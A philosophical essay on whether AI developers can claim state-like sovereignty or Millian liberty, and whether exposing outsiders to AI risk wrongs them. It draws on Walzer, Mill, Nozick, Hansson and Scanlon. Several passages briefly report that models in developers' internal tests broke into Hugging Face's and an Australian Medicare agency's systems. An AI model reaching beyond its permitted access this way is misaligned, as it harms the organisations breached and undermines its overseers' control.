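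The political theorist David Ciepley thinks this leaves out the government's part in creating corporations. González-Ricoy (2021) recounts in *Little Republics* that Ciepley traces both the early business corporation and the modern constitutional republic to the medieval chartered town. The Crown gave the English East India Company powers to pass regulations, imprison people and wage war. Modern companies have narrower powers, but Ciepley argues that these too come from government. A corporation can hold property in its own name indefinitely, and a shareholder's creditors can't seize that property to settle the shareholder's debts. People couldn't arrange this by contract alone, because a contract doesn't bind creditors who never signed it.

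If Ciepley is right, the government that granted a developer its powers can attach conditions to them, and the developer can't describe regulation as an intrusion on powers it held before any government was involved. This is a good argument against corporate sovereignty, but a fairly narrow one. It doesn't apply to a billionaire who trains a model in his own name, although few people could raise enough money to do that without a corporation. It also gives foreigners no say, since the grant typically comes from an American state such as Delaware.

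In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it runs, and she thinks most American employers fit the description. González-Ricoy summarises her view as that corporations under laissez-faire capitalism are small dictatorships, which restrict civil liberties, watch people closely, and can punish disobedience with instant exile. Landemore and Ferreras's *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016) describes the usual government of investor-owned companies as oligarchic and unequal, and argues that if a firm is comparable to a state, the reasons for democracy in the state also apply to the firm.

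González-Ricoy complains that people who compare firms to states seldom look closely at the kind of authority involved. He considers four differences: managers can only dismiss or demote people, not use physical force; employees choose their jobs, whereas people are born into states and find it hard to leave; managers' orders cover less of life than a state's laws; and the firm's authority is subordinate to the state's. He concludes that none defeats the analogy, because each is either smaller than it looks or not what makes unaccountable power objectionable. He therefore argues that employers should presumptively respect civil liberties, follow something like the rule of law, and be accountable to their staff. Critics reply that such limits would make firms less efficient. He answers that many would reduce efficiency little or not at all, and that justice limits how much efficiency can count.

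He seems to be right about the workplace. A cashier has much the same complaint about an arbitrary boss whether or not a higher court exists. But sovereignty is a claim to the final say, so the firm's subordination matters far more to that claim than to the cashier's complaint. One can accept his whole defence of the analogy and still deny that firms have anything like sovereignty.

The analogy between firms and states is also awkward for a developer to adopt. Its defenders use it to argue that managers should be more accountable, so a firm that claimed to resemble a state would invite demands for elections. The firm might answer that Walzer defends the rights of undemocratic states too, but it would first have to show that it had a common life to protect.

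Democracy inside a firm would not necessarily help outsiders either. González-Ricoy defines authority as the ability to issue commands that people generally obey. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency, but OpenAI issued no commands to either organisation. A principle that gives a vote to everyone subject to an organisation's commands would therefore have given neither of them a vote. Even if OpenAI's staff had elected every manager, they could have voted unanimously for the same tests and done the same damage.

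### Control without authority

Some writers nonetheless call large technology companies sovereign, or nearly so, because of how much they control. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, thinks this confuses control with authority, which he defines as legitimate control. His example is the phone apps that governments wanted during the Covid-19 pandemic to tell people when they had been near someone infected. The apps worked badly without help from Apple and Google, whose software runs most phones. The companies offered a system that kept the data on people's phones, so health authorities couldn't build central databases. Britain and Germany eventually accepted it, but France found the restrictions too tight and built its own app.

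Apple and Google clearly had great control, and they may well have used it to protect people's privacy. For Roberts, whether the people affected had consented is a separate question. He thinks consent can come through democratic procedures or strong accountability (input legitimacy), or through a company meeting public needs effectively (output legitimacy). He finds that the big technology companies have a high degree of control over AI but weak input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, so he calls them "quasi-sovereigns" at most.

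Even that may be slightly generous. Good results are hard to count as a kind of consent, since someone can benefit from a decision she would have refused. Output legitimacy also offers little to the people who are harmed. If a model helps cure a disease in Ohio and helps someone poison a reservoir in Peru, the cure doesn't make the Peruvians' exposure to that risk any more voluntary.

Developers sometimes respond to such doubts by adopting procedures that look like a government's, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls legal mimicry. Social media companies set up court-like bodies to review their decisions about users' posts. This may have made those decisions fairer, but it didn't justify the companies having so much power over public debate. According to the paper, private constitutions for AI models have the same problem, because no identifiable political community wrote them.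 *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a thoughtful and transparent corporate document can't confer democratic authority, and suggests that the public might help write the principles and public bodies might interpret them.

That would be an improvement for the citizens who took part. But if Americans wrote the principles, people in Peru would be no better represented than before.

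*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes technology billionaires who want something closer to real sovereignty. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies set up their own local governments, with taxes, courts and school districts, if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down. In Texas, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX promoted a company town called Starbase, whose residents, mostly people connected with the firm, voted in May 2025 to make it a city. According to Atal, documents promoting the plan noted that the town would appoint its own environmental regulators and shield the company's operations from lawsuits by non-residents. Local groups accuse SpaceX of polluting the water supply, so a duty not to harm might matter to those non-residents.

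In such cases a company gains political standing at the expense of the people around it. Atal also points to the two-tier shares that many technology companies use, which let founders keep control even after other people buy most of the stock. These founders don't really answer to the company's other owners, let alone to a people.

Some of these founders want territory, which shows that they know what their firms lack. Dryden Brown, who runs Praxis, a venture to found a new kind of state, says he went to Greenland to try to buy it and found that "they do not want to be bought". Even if he had bought the land, the Greenlanders would not have become his people, as Walzer's example of the Prussian king shows.

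These companies are also less independent than they can seem. In the same collection, Taggart and Schindler describe governments pressing technology firms into national projects. They cite the White House launch of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, as an example of private technology serving national strategy. Singh and Reuel likewise find that states and AI firms often strengthen each other, with governments providing subsidies and chips and firms providing surveillance tools and weapons. A developer that depends on its government in this way has trouble claiming to be a separate sovereign, though its government may be very willing to claim sovereignty on its behalf.

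### Joining, leaving and promising

Firms can defend their authority better by appealing to consent than by comparing themselves with states. Nobody chooses where to be born, but every engineer at Anthropic applied for the job, every investor chose to invest, and every customer accepted the terms. If voluntary agreement makes authority legitimate, a good firm has a stronger claim to legitimacy than any state. Leaving a firm is also easier than leaving a country, because it doesn't require learning a new language or seeking asylum.

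This is a strong argument for leaving a firm's internal affairs alone. A company of researchers may choose its own mission, culture and colleagues, much as a monastery or an orchestra may. But the argument doesn't cover the firm's effects on people who never joined. A customer who cancels her chatbot subscription still faces the risk that someone else will use the chatbot to hack her hospital.

Insiders' freedom to leave might still protect outsiders indirectly. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a developer that ignored its staff's moral objections could lose people it needs. Those who leave can also warn the public if they are free to speak. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to take away shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the provision. But leaving can also increase the danger.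 Several researchers left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave outsiders another frontier developer to worry about. Whether outsiders are safer as a result depends on how Anthropic behaves and on whether it leads its competitors to take more care or only to move faster.

Developers can also write duties to outsiders into their own structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit named in the company's certificate, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, including outsiders. If shareholders are impatient, a director who decides to delay a dangerous release can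 therefore point to a legal duty to consider those outsiders.

But the same statute provides that directors owe no duty to those people merely because their interests are affected. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and normally only if they together hold at least two per cent of the shares. In Hohfeld's terms, outsiders have no claim corresponding to the directors' duty concerning them. A Peruvian clinic could sue for damages under some other law, if it could find a court to hear the case, but it couldn't ask a Delaware judge to make the directors weigh its interests properly.

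Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees are supposed to keep the company to its mission when investors would prefer something else. However, they choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust provides oversight that is partly independent of investors, but the people whom the company might harm can neither appoint nor remove the trustees.

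OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its business, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. Public officials also have some power, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and negotiated conditions before they let the company reorganise. This comes closer to outside accountability than Anthropic's trust does. But both are American state officials, and an Australian agency can do little more than write to them. OpenAI already had this structure when its agent got into the Medicare portal, yet the agency heard nothing from the company for twelve weeks.

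The events of November 2023 also suggest that insiders' freedom to leave can work against outsiders. OpenAI's board, which controlled the company through a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Whether or not the board was right, it was the closest thing outsiders had to a representative within OpenAI. Altman was back within five days, largely because staff threatened to leave. The board could not easily uphold a duty to humanity when only employees and investors were in a position to apply pressure.

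A developer that wanted to answer to outsiders could more simply promise, in a binding document, to notify and compensate anyone whose systems its models damage, and agree to let those people sue on the promise in their own countries' courts. They would then have their own claim, whether or not they were shareholders, employees or Americans.

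## Whether the liberty of individuals is a sound model for firms and states

A developer might refuse to make such promises because it regards its affairs as its own, much as a person's career or religion is. Governments make a similar claim when they tell foreigners not to interfere. Both borrow from an idea about individual people, most famously stated in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

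### Mill's sovereign individual

Under Mill's harm principle, society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. If a man is drinking himself to death, his neighbours may argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not lock up his gin. Mill meant the rule to cover pressure from public opinion as well as legal penalties.

Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," but in the same passage he says that people answer to society for conduct that concerns others. Anyone who applies this sovereignty to a firm or a state must also accept the limit or explain why an organisation should have more liberty than a human being.

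Nearly everything people do affects somebody, so Mill had to say which effects count. He protected conduct that directly affects only the person who acts, or that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A punch is therefore protected in a boxing match but not in the street. He also denied that harm always justifies interference. Whoever wins a post in an overcrowded profession disappoints the other candidates, but Mill thought society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

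Mill gives less support to minimal duties than his reputation suggests. He thought society could make people testify in court, share in the common defence and sometimes save a life. Where holding a person to account would do more harm than good, he says the person's own conscience has to take the judge's place, and should judge all the more strictly because no one else can. A developer whose victims live abroad and can't sue it is in much the same position.

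### Whether a firm is an agent in its own right

A firm can have an individual's liberty only if it is enough like an individual. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states are agents distinct from their members. Much of their case rests on what happens when a group tries to reason consistently. Suppose three directors agree to release a model only if it is safe and its weights are secure.

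| Director | Is the model safe? | Are the weights secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then follows its own rule, it releases the model, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. A group that wants its decisions to be consistent will sometimes have to act against the view of most of its members, and List and Pettit think it then makes sense to treat the group as having a view of its own.

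This is a good reason to hold firms responsible. Suppose B was right about the weights and C was right about safety. The board has then released an unsafe and badly guarded model despite two correct warnings, even though each director voted in good faith. Somebody should still answer for the release, and the firm is the obvious candidate.

Moral agency is a much weaker reason to give liberties to firms than to individuals. *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* argues that corporations have only a "secondary moral agency", because human beings create, operate and perpetuate them. According to the paper, this secondary agency is enough to explain the responsibilities that the UN's Guiding Principles give to business, without making corporations full moral persons.

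Lovett and Riedener (2021) argue in *Group Agents and Moral Status* that if agency alone gave an organisation the moral standing of a person, Goldman Sachs could demand the vote, and Standard Oil could have pleaded for its life when the US government broke it up in 1911. Both demands seem absurd, yet it does seem possible to wrong an organisation in some ways. Someone who promises Oxford University to set up a graduate programme, and then goes on holiday instead, still owes the university something after everyone who negotiated the contract has left.

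Lovett and Riedener argue that people have an interest in doing impressive things together. Breaking a promise to Oxford frustrates its members' interest in taking part in something that succeeds, so the duty is owed to them rather than to Oxford itself. But an interest gives someone a claim only if it greatly outweighs the legitimate interests on the other side. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in keeping Standard Oil whole, since it was his life's project. The customers it overcharged and the competitors it ruined had stronger interests in breaking it up, though those interests could not have justified killing Rockefeller.

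Engineers at a frontier developer have this kind of interest too. Together they can solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and they may reasonably care about that for its own sake. A pensioner whose fund holds a few shares in the company has hardly any part in it. So the developer's liberties seem to come from its members, some much more than others, and those liberties must be weighed against the interests of people the developer might harm.

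This account assumes that organisations have no welfare of their own because they aren't conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively supports the claim that they aren't conscious, using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system combines information as a whole. That theory is contested, so the support is modest.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, accepts for the sake of argument that groups aren't conscious but denies that this settles whether things can go well or badly for them. On one common theory, someone's life goes better when their desires are fulfilled. Firms have goals and plans, and if a desire is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, they plausibly have desires too. Takahashi also points out that a company that raised pay and dividends for no good reason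 would benefit its staff and shareholders without obviously benefiting itself.

Takahashi may be right, but the question is new and it seems too early to be confident either way. The answer matters less here than it might appear, because Takahashi leans towards giving groups only partial moral status. Even full status wouldn't give a developer the liberty it wants, since Rockefeller, who had full status as a person, still wasn't free to poison a river.

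### Limited liability, scale and trade

A firm has a weaker claim to Mill's liberty than a person does in several ways. Mill's individual may live as he likes "subject to such consequences as may follow", but a company's owners have arranged not to bear all of the consequences. Isiksel (2019) notes that corporations often have legal rights that individuals lack, alone or in association, including limited liability, which shields members from the company's debts and liabilities. If a developer with $10 billion in assets does $50 billion of damage, its shareholders may lose everything they invested, but the victims or their governments will have to bear most of the remaining cost. A careless driver may also be unable to pay for all the damage he does, but he can lose his house, whereas limited liability protects the shareholders' homes.

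Limited liability may still be a good policy, since few people would invest in a large company if they could lose their homes over it. But legislatures adopt it for its results, so, like the corporate powers that Ciepley described, it can come with conditions.

Scale also matters. Mill could leave a great deal to individual judgment partly because most individuals can't do much damage by living foolishly. Someone who gives bad medical advice over dinner may harm a few friends, but a developer that makes the same mistake in a popular model gives the advice to a very large number of people, many of whom can't tell that it's wrong.

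It's also hard to find anything a firm does that concerns only itself. It has no body or soul of its own to harm. Its pay and office rules probably come closest, because the staff they affect have agreed to work there. Research kept inside the firm can also affect outsiders, since the intrusions of 2026 began in developers' internal tests.

Mill didn't think that businesses had the liberty of individuals. "Trade is a social act," he wrote, and someone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests and so comes, in principle, within society's jurisdiction. He supported free trade, but on different grounds from the principle of individual liberty. Governments had once fixed prices and regulated manufacturing, which he thought was wrong only because it didn't work. He considered it undeniable in principle that governments could regulate employers to protect workers in dangerous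 jobs, or sellers to prevent fraud.

So Mill would judge a rule on frontier models by whether it achieved its purpose without an unreasonable burden. He might well have opposed many of the rules governments now propose. A developer could quote him against a badly designed licensing scheme, but not to support the claim that licensing itself violates the developer's freedom.

### The people behind the firm

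In 2011, the presidential candidate Mitt Romney told a heckler at the Iowa State Fair, "Corporations are people, my friend." He meant that whatever a company earns ultimately goes to people. His point is serious, though people laughed at him for it. A government can't stop a firm from publishing research without stopping the researchers, or take its profits without taking them from somebody.

The libertarian version of this argument begins with the rights of individuals. In *Corporations and Rights* (1979), Roger Pilon treats those rights as claims to property in oneself, one's actions and things in the world. On this view, a corporation is legitimate if the acts that create it are legitimate. If a hundred people may each write software and sign contracts, they may write software together under a contract.

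American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Supreme Court let a family's chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to cover certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The majority said that protecting the company's religious liberty protected the people who owned and controlled it. It also stressed that the government had another way to provide the contraceptives, so it didn't think it was letting the owners' consciences override the employees' interests.

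Firms' freedoms can matter because people's freedoms do, but a firm can't derive from its members a liberty that none of them has. Mill derives the freedom to combine from the liberty of each individual, "within the same limits", and only for purposes that don't involve harm to others. Pilon's approach even makes limited liability harder to defend, at least when the claims come from people who never dealt with the firm, because they never agreed to the limit. A libertarian might answer that a passive shareholder never owed these people anything, because he did nothing to them. That is fair, but it is a поor defense of a founder who runs the company.

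The developer's customers probably have the best claim to Mill's protection. He says that a ban on a product may infringe the buyer's liberty, though not the producer's or seller's. If a government forbids the developer to let its model answer questions about toxic compounds, a chemistry student who wants to ask one loses something, and so do thousands of others with innocent reasons for asking. Mill also warns that governments easily abuse their power to prevent crimes, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier.

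Mill's example was poison. He thought governments would be right to ban it if its only use were murder. Because it also has legitimate uses, such as killing rats, he suggested making the seller label it and record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. He rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate because it would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible.

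A developer could treat its most dangerous capabilities in much the same way, by answering ordinary questions freely and checking who is asking for detailed help with nerve agents. It couldn't do this after publishing the weights, because people could then use the model without going through the developer. Mill's compromise therefore works better for hosted models than for published ones. This isn't a reason for governments to forbid all publication, since many models can't do anything nearly so dangerous. But the customer's liberty isn't a strong reason to publish a dangerous model if most customers could get what they need from a hosted one.

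### States as persons

The domestic analogy applies the same kind of reasoning to states. According to *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, writers such as Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel traditionally compared states to individuals who live in society without a common government but still have obligations under natural law. The analogy therefore included duties from the start, and it also included equality. Vattel wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. If the United States has a liberty because it resembles a person, Peru has one too, and neither country's liberty can include doing as it pleases to the other.

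A state's decisions, unlike a person's decision to fast, bind people who voted against them and children who didn't vote. Mill's principle exists largely to protect those people from the majority, so it would be odd to use it to argue that the majority's decisions are its own private business.

Mill sometimes defended communities against foreigners. In *On Liberty* he discusses the Mormons, who had settled in Utah and practised polygamy, and an English writer who wanted to launch a "civilisade" to stop them. Mill disliked polygamy but knew of no right that one community had to force another to be civilised, provided the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave. The first condition applies the harm principle to a community. The second makes membership more like a choice, and so makes the settlement more like an individual who lives as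 he pleases.

Walzer compares an individual's area of personal choice with a community's area of political choice. His critics replied that people normally respect only the uncoerced choices of minimally rational adults, and asked why foreigners should then respect a dictator's choices. Walzer answered that a community isn't deranged just because it produces an authoritarian government, and that no people has ever chosen its institutions at one moment from a full list of options. He thought that protecting only democracies would be like protecting only individuals who had come to hold approved opinions.

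This argument works against critics who care only about results, but not against those who care about who made the choice. If a man's brother locks him in the cellar and signs cheques in his name, the bank shouldn't honour them, even if the purchases are sensible. Walzer has other reasons for keeping foreign armies out of a country ruled this way, and some are stronger than the comparison with individual choice.

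Walzer leaves open how far the area of political choice extends, even when the decision is perfectly democratic. That area can't exclude every decision that affects foreigners. When the Federal Reserve raises American interest rates, some borrowers in Mexico pay more, but giving them a veto would go too far, and so would letting Brazil veto every American model. Like the losses of Mill's disappointed candidates, many losses that one country causes another are side effects of managing its own affairs, and they give the other country no claim.

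Taking over another people's decision is different. Suppose every people has a claim that outsiders not determine its constitution or religion. In Hohfeld's terms, outsiders then have a duty not to do so, and Americans owe that duty to Algerians. American self-determination therefore can't include a liberty to determine Algeria's institutions. Each people's right to self-determination is limited because every other people has the same right. Walzer found a similar thought in the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* quotes Isaiah Berlin's account, in which Herder didn't see why a community absorbed in developing its own talent should not "respect a similar activity on the part of others".

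### The Swedish chemical

Walzer's clearest example of taking over another people's decision is set in an imagined Algeria and involves no soldiers. Revolutionaries promise a secular democracy with equal rights but create a military dictatorship and religious republic that represses its critics and returns women to their traditional subordination. Nobody has tested the regime's popularity at the polls, but it has deep roots in Algerian history and religion.

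Walzer imagines that the Swedish government has a chemical that would turn every Algerian, rulers included, into a Swedish-style social democrat if someone added it to the water supply. It would wipe out their political and religious culture and give them the knowledge and will to build a government that respects rights. They would not feel any loss. Walzer designed the case to remove the usual objections to intervention, such as deaths and disproportionate force. He is still certain that the Swedes shouldn't use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, and an outsider's preference can't override that.

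Most readers will probably agree, but the example doesn't quite prove what Walzer wants it to. It would be wrong to drug even one Algerian, because people are sovereign over their own minds. Perhaps the plan is so repellent only because it does this to millions of people, in which case the community needn't have any claim of its own.

Suppose instead that Sweden drugs only the two hundred officers who run Algeria, who then write a social democratic constitution. Everyone else's mind is untouched. The other Algerians still seem to have a complaint, since foreigners have in effect chosen their constitution. Their complaint is that their political future should depend on what Algerians do, including whether they put up with the officers. It isn't about losing a vote, since they didn't have much say under the officers either. Walzer's communal right seems to explain something here that individual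 rights over one's own mind don't.

Suppose instead that the Swedes sell the chemical in honestly labelled bottles, and most Algerians decide to drink it. The rest would hardly recognise their country. That would be a real loss, but their fellow citizens would have caused it by changing their minds, as happens when most of a country converts to a new religion. So the lack of consent explains much of what is wrong in the original case.

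An Algerian feminist might still ask whose values the Swedes are respecting when they leave her government alone. Walzer admits that it may seem paradoxical for Algerians to have a right to a state that violates their rights. He answers, as he did about rebels, that foreigners must wait until her movement is strong enough to change Algerian politics itself. This may not satisfy her. But the Swedes can still argue for their values without putting the chemical in the water. Mill would have let missionaries go to Utah to argue against polygamy, and presumably he would have let the Swedes send books to Algiers. Wolff was stricter and thought that states shouldn't try to influence each other's religions at all.

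### A developer in Sweden's place

Suppose an American company supplies the AI tutor that most Algerian children use at school, and secretly adjusts it to make them less religious. The lessons are good, and the children grow up pleased with how they turned out. The tutor helped to produce their satisfaction, so it doesn't show that they or their parents consented, just as the absence of a sense of loss wouldn't excuse the Swedes.

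The company can't defend itself by saying that it may design its products as it likes, and Washington can't defend the company by appealing to American self-determination, because they are deciding what sort of country Algeria will be. If anyone has a right to self-determination in this case, it is the Algerians. The same would be true if the company left the schools alone but quietly slanted the advice its model gave to ministers, which would be closer to drugging the two hundred officers.

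No existing model works like the chemical. People argue with chatbots, ignore them and switch to others. Developers mostly aren't trying to convert anyone. A model trained largely on English text may carry American assumptions into Algerian homes without anyone planning it. That gives Algerians a weaker complaint than a secret campaign would, especially if they can notice the slant and correct for it. The complaint becomes stronger if the developer learns about the slant and could tell its customers, but doesn't.

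Walzer wrote in 1980 that an internal decision can turn a country around in a way that no foreign decision "short of a decision to invade" could. The chemical he imagined, which would change a whole population's politics through its water supply, is a fictional exception. An AI system that taught most of a country's children and advised most of its officials might become a real one, although it would have to be much more widely used, and influence its users much more, than anything Walzer's critics could have pointed to at the time.

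### Printing, opium and the choice to use AI

An obvious objection is that foreign technology and trade have been remaking societies for centuries. Printing helped Luther's ideas break the Catholic Church's hold on much of northern Europe, and machine-made cloth from Lancashire put many Indian spinners and weavers out of work. Few people think Gutenberg needed the world's permission. If AI changes Algeria, perhaps it will only be doing what books and cotton did to other societies.

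The natural reply is that people chose to take up printing. A reader could put a book down, and a country could adopt the press and adapt it to its own purposes. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul in the 1490s, but the Ottoman sultan didn't license a Muslim to print books in Turkish until the 1720s. The man he licensed, Ibrahim Müteferrika, started with a dictionary. The technology was foreign, but people in Istanbul decided when to adopt it and what to print. The delay may have deprived Ottoman readers of a great deal, which is a reason to think that their rulers chose badly, but not that foreigners should have chosen for them.

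Trade has a worse record. Mill listed China's ban on importing opium among the restrictions that infringed the buyer's liberty. By 1859 Britain had fought one war with China over the trade and was in the middle of another. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which had run opium production in Bengal. Chinese smokers may have bought the drug willingly, at least at first, but their government tried to keep it out, and Britain used warships to prevent that. India under British rule wasn't free to set its own tariffs on Lancashire cloth either. These are two of the best-known examples of trade changing a society, and they don't support the objection very well, because people now condemn much of what Britain did there, largely for denying China and India the choice.

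Choice therefore seems to account for most of the difference, but it has to be a choice that people can really make. Mill requires consent to be "undeceived", which rules out the secretly adjusted tutor, even if schools signed up for it willingly. A printer in Wittenberg couldn't alter a Bible once it was on someone's shelf in Denmark, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight for every school that depends on it. An honest offer therefore doesn't guarantee that later versions will be honest. Published weights are more like books, because the developer can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

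Individual choices can also add up to something that few people would have chosen. The Indian weaver lost business when his customers bought machine-made cloth, though he never bought any himself. If every employer in Algiers expects applicants to use a foreign model, a graduate who dislikes it can refuse only by staying unemployed. Mill would treat much of this as a normal result of competition, and he is probably right where people lose income or convenience. Losing control over schools or courts is harder to accept, because a community is supposed to decide such matters politically. Some of these choices have to be made collectively, and Algeria's parliament is better placed to make them than an American company selling the model.

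Collective choice is harder to invoke when the government isn't a parliament. Suppose Algeria's imagined dictators ban foreign chatbots because dissidents use them to read banned history. Under Walzer's presumption of fit, foreign governments would have to treat the ban as Algerian policy. Mill would object that it violates the rights of the would-be users. Walzer's strongest reasons concern invading armies, and a developer that let dissidents connect anyway would be acting more like a foreign radio station. It seems permissible to answer people who have sought out the service, provided that the developer tells them the truth and doesn't try to steer them, because that would respect their choices without claiming authority over their country's.

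Walzer had another reason for keeping political communities separate, which neither kind of choice fully addresses. He worried that if politics moved to a single global arena and went badly, there would be "no place left for political refuge" and no examples of alternatives. Similarly, if most of the world's schools and ministries freely adopted the same two or three models, no country would have wronged another, but a mistake in those models would affect them all at once, and fewer places would differ enough to reveal it. This is a reason to want many developers and local variants, but it doesn't show that any particular sale violates a duty.

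A right to refuse a technology also protects people only from the changes that their own use of it would bring. Even if Algeria banned a foreign model from every school and office, a criminal in another country could still use that model to hack Algerian hospitals.

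## Whether exposing others to risk breaks a duty not to harm them

That criminal may never come along. Apart from cases like the intrusions of 2026, most of the harms people fear from frontier models haven't happened, and many never will. If a developer publishes a dangerous model and nobody misuses it, patients in Algiers are as healthy as before, and it's hard to say what the developer has done to them.

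Good luck does little to excuse exposing others to risk. A man who fires a rifle across a crowded square and misses everyone has still done something wrong, and the people there can object even though none of them was hurt. But a ban on every risk would be absurd. Driving to the shops gives each pedestrian on the route a tiny chance of death, and keeping a gas boiler in a block of flats does the same to the neighbours. A theory of risk imposition (exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows) has to explain why the shot is wrong and the drive is permissible, in a way that also determines what AI developers may do.

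Societies usually deal with dangerous but useful activities by making people pay for the damage they cause. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or be compensated, so the risk of extinction is a hard test for any theory that relies on compensation.

### Nozick on compensation

Nozick gives developers strong property rights, but he gives everyone else equally strong rights against them. In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he admits that he can't easily say how such rights apply to risk. One possible rule is that an act violates someone's rights once its expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) reaches some fixed level. Nozick doubts that his tradition has a principled way to set that level, because it recognises no minimum harm and counts even stealing a pin as a violation of the owner's rights.

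Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky activity: forbid it, allow it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually harms, or allow it if they compensate everyone they endanger. Accident law roughly follows the second. Nozick thinks that approach fails for harms that people dread. If anyone could break a stranger's arm as long as they paid the victim, people would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would get nothing for that fear.

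Paying after the harm is also impossible in the case of extinction, since no victims would be left to claim and no company would be left to pay. A developer could at least pay in advance. American regulators typically value a one-in-a-million risk of death at ten dollars or a little more per person. At ten dollars, a developer whose model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would owe $80 billion. If the chance were 2%, the same rate would give $200,000 each, or $1.6 quadrillion in total, more than ten times the world's annual output. Regulators don't intend the rate for such large risks, and many people would presumably ask for more or refuse at any price.

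The remaining option is to prohibit the risky activity, and Nozick thinks that people who do this sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. For example, someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive loses something that most people rely on, so those who become safer should make up for the loss, perhaps by paying for taxis. He doesn't think compensation is owed to someone who plays Russian roulette on other people, or to someone who uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. Training a frontier model seems more like using the dangerous process than like driving. So on Nozick's principles, if outsiders could rightly stop a developer from endangering them, they would probably owe the developer nothing.

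### Hansson on fair exchange

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that other considerations can override it. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to risk when this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian faces some danger from drivers, but she also benefits from ambulances and food deliveries, and may drive herself. Speed limits and compulsory insurance make the exchange fairer.

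Hansson's test concerns the arrangement before anything goes wrong, so it applies easily to extinction. A developer would have to show that the people it endangers get a fair deal. A villager in Peru might eventually get cheaper medicine because of frontier models, but she poses no comparable danger to the developer's staff, has no say in the rules they follow, and gets none of the profits. Frontier development therefore does badly on the test at present, though better rules and wider sharing of the benefits would help.

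Whether the villager gains an advantage depends on the alternative used for comparison, which Hansson's principle doesn't by itself specify. She may gain a great deal compared with a world that never has advanced AI, but lose compared with one in which developers take ten more years and make fewer mistakes, unless she has an illness that can't wait that long.

### Oberdiek on autonomy

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the American legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people exposed to a risk lose some autonomy even if the risk never turns into harm, because living autonomously requires a decent range of acceptable options. Suppose someone sets a trap on one of several paths across a field. A walker who takes another path isn't hurt, but she had fewer safe paths than she thought.

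Critics can fairly object to calling every risk a loss, because risk often reflects ignorance. If a trap on a path had a broken spring all along, the path was safe, and it isn't clear what a walker lost. But people have to plan using the evidence they have, and someone who learns that a path may hold a trap can't sensibly treat it as a safe route.

A risk of extinction fits Oberdiek's account well in one respect, because the villager can't move away from it and every plan she has for her children depends on extinction not happening. But this is just as true of a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, and few people would say that such a risk had ruined her autonomy. Oberdiek gives a plausible reason why endangering people can wrong them, but he has to draw on contractualism to explain how much danger is too much.

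### Contractualist tests before and after the outcome

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. His theory, contractualism, compares individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. Applying the theory to risk requires deciding whether to measure each person's complaint before or after the outcome is known.

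If we measure complaints after the outcome (*ex post*), the complaint of someone killed by a falling aeroplane is the loss of her life. No single passenger's holiday outweighs that, so this test would prohibit all air travel. If we measure complaints beforehand (*ex ante*), hers is the loss of her life multiplied by its tiny probability, and flying is permissible. But the *ex ante* test can be too lenient. It might allow a compulsory drug trial that was certain to kill one person in a million, as long as nobody knew who it would be and everyone could expect to gain a little.

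The two tests give very different results for extinction. If everyone dies, everyone has the strongest possible complaint, and no survivor has a benefit to weigh against it. The test done afterwards would therefore forbid any chance of extinction, however small, which can't be right. The test done beforehand allows quite a lot of risk. For a child with seventy years ahead of her, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of about 37 minutes, and a model that helped to cure one common disease could easily be worth more than that. At a 2% chance, she would expect to lose about 17 months. She might reasonably reject that, while a dying man of eighty might accept much worse odds.

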